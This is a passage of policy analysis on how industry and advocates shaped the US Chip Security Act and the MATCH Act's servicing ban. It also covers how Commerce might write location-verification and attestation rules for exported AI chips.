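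Industry probably also helped shape the attestation option. It requires an American company to keep "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of its chips, which describes how a large cloud provider runs a data centre, so someone familiar with that business may well have suggested it. The option most obviously benefits companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but Nvidia also gains because its biggest American customers would have less reason to complain about its products.

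Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from SIA, lengthened the deadlines. That is possible, but SIA is not known to have asked for one year. Commerce had an equally good reason to want more time, because 180 days was very little for a small agency to set up a new kind of check. Huizenga also acknowledged the administration's help.

The feasibility study is different because the associations had asked for something similar in their letter. The June text requires Commerce to identify feasible mechanisms and analyse their costs before it writes the rules. The associations wanted an open-ended review, but the June text sets a deadline, and the requirement would follow the study automatically, without another vote in Congress.

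### Other influences on the text

Supporters of location checks also influenced the wording. The May 2025 text did not mention pings. Two months later, the draft named "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, the method that IAPS researchers had described in 2024. The draft matches their proposal about as closely as it matches any industry request, although other researchers were promoting similar ideas and the sponsors already wanted location checks.

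The sponsors seem to have been building a coalition as well. The June text adds the House Energy and Commerce Committee to the committees that receive Commerce's reports and requires the Defense Department to report on the Chinese military's use of AI. These additions gave more members a reason to care about the bill and made it fit better in a defence package. When FDD Action asked for votes in March, it listed a "robust stakeholder engagement process" among the bill's features, so advocates also considered consultation a selling point.

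Other changes went against the exporters' interests. In the original bill, only licence holders had to provide information for Commerce's record of chips abroad. By March, people in the supply chain who did not need a licence also had to provide information on request. This requirement is the private-sector mandate that CBO counted. It closes a gap, since a reseller might know more about a missing chip than Nvidia does. Chip makers probably did not lobby for it.

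The 2025 drafts also offered exporters a possible reward by directing Commerce to consider faster licensing for chips with improved security. The June text still directs Commerce to develop "incentives" but no longer mentions faster licensing. Commerce could offer it anyway, but exporters would have had a stronger claim to it under the older wording.

In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD reportedly wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. If the final talks changed very little, the companies did not get much at that stage. They may already have won the changes that mattered most to them, or the Megaspeed affair may have made further concessions too embarrassing.

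### The servicing ban in the MATCH Act

The third chip measure in the defence package shows a similar concession. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered by Representative Baumgartner of Washington state, gives its full name as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. It would stop the sale of the most essential chipmaking equipment to China and other countries of concern, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly.

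An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from servicing certain machines they had already sold to China. The version in the defence package lets them do so with American permission. The Business Times calls this a small win for equipment makers. It could be a large one if BIS routinely approves the work, because complex machines need regular maintenance, but it will make almost no difference if BIS refuses every request.

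ASML has an obvious interest, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. But the Dutch and Japanese governments also had reasons to object, and administration officials had given technical feedback on the bill. Even here, where an identifiable group benefits from a single late edit, the result does not show whose request mattered.

Under the MATCH Act, ASML has to persuade BIS each time it needs a licence, whereas under the Chip Security Act, Nvidia could influence the general rule once and benefit for years. This makes the first round of rule-making especially valuable to Nvidia.

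### What Commerce would decide

Two very different rules could satisfy the June text. A strict one might require daily pings for Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, surprise audits of isolated sites, prompt reports of failures and a full register of chips abroad. A lenient one might accept attestations from a long list of "reliable" operators, require one announced audit a year elsewhere, and omit the reports and the register. Smugglers would evade the lenient rule much more easily, particularly by working through an operator on the trusted list.

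Commerce's power to vary the requirements by region and company gives every company a reason to ask for special treatment. A neocloud might argue that it deserves the same terms as Amazon, and a friendly government might argue that its national champion is reliable. BIS would have to judge these claims using information largely from the applicants.

The timetable favours organisations that are already prepared. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress its recommendations by 29 July 2027 and a proposed rule by 27 September. The department would then have about three months to consider public comments and finish the rule. Nvidia could provide test results, cost figures and draft language within weeks. IAPS and FDD Action could also respond, but they do not have Nvidia's data on how often chips fail to answer location checks.

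The June text requires Commerce to consult companies in the supply chain, security and privacy experts, and researchers, but does not specify how much weight each should get. Nvidia's general counsel was reportedly in regular contact with the commerce secretary and the head of BIS, so the company would not need to rely on public comments. Publishing a record of such meetings would at least let Congress compare companies' requests with the rule, which is hard to do for the bill itself.

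Lawsuits would probably play a smaller part than they do in most disputes over federal rules. The June text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that usually governs public comment and court challenges. The bill still requires Commerce to propose the rule and consult the public. But an exporter that thought the final rule badly reasoned, or a campaigner who thought it too weak, would struggle to get a court to overturn it. A claim that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers might have a better chance.

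Congress would have its best chance to intervene when Commerce submits its recommendations. The report must be unclassified, apart from a possible annex, and must name the checks Commerce plans to propose. Members would then have about 60 days to object before the proposed rule was due. By then Democrats will control both houses, and Foster and the other sponsors could ask why the list left out a check that Nvidia already requires of some foreign customers.
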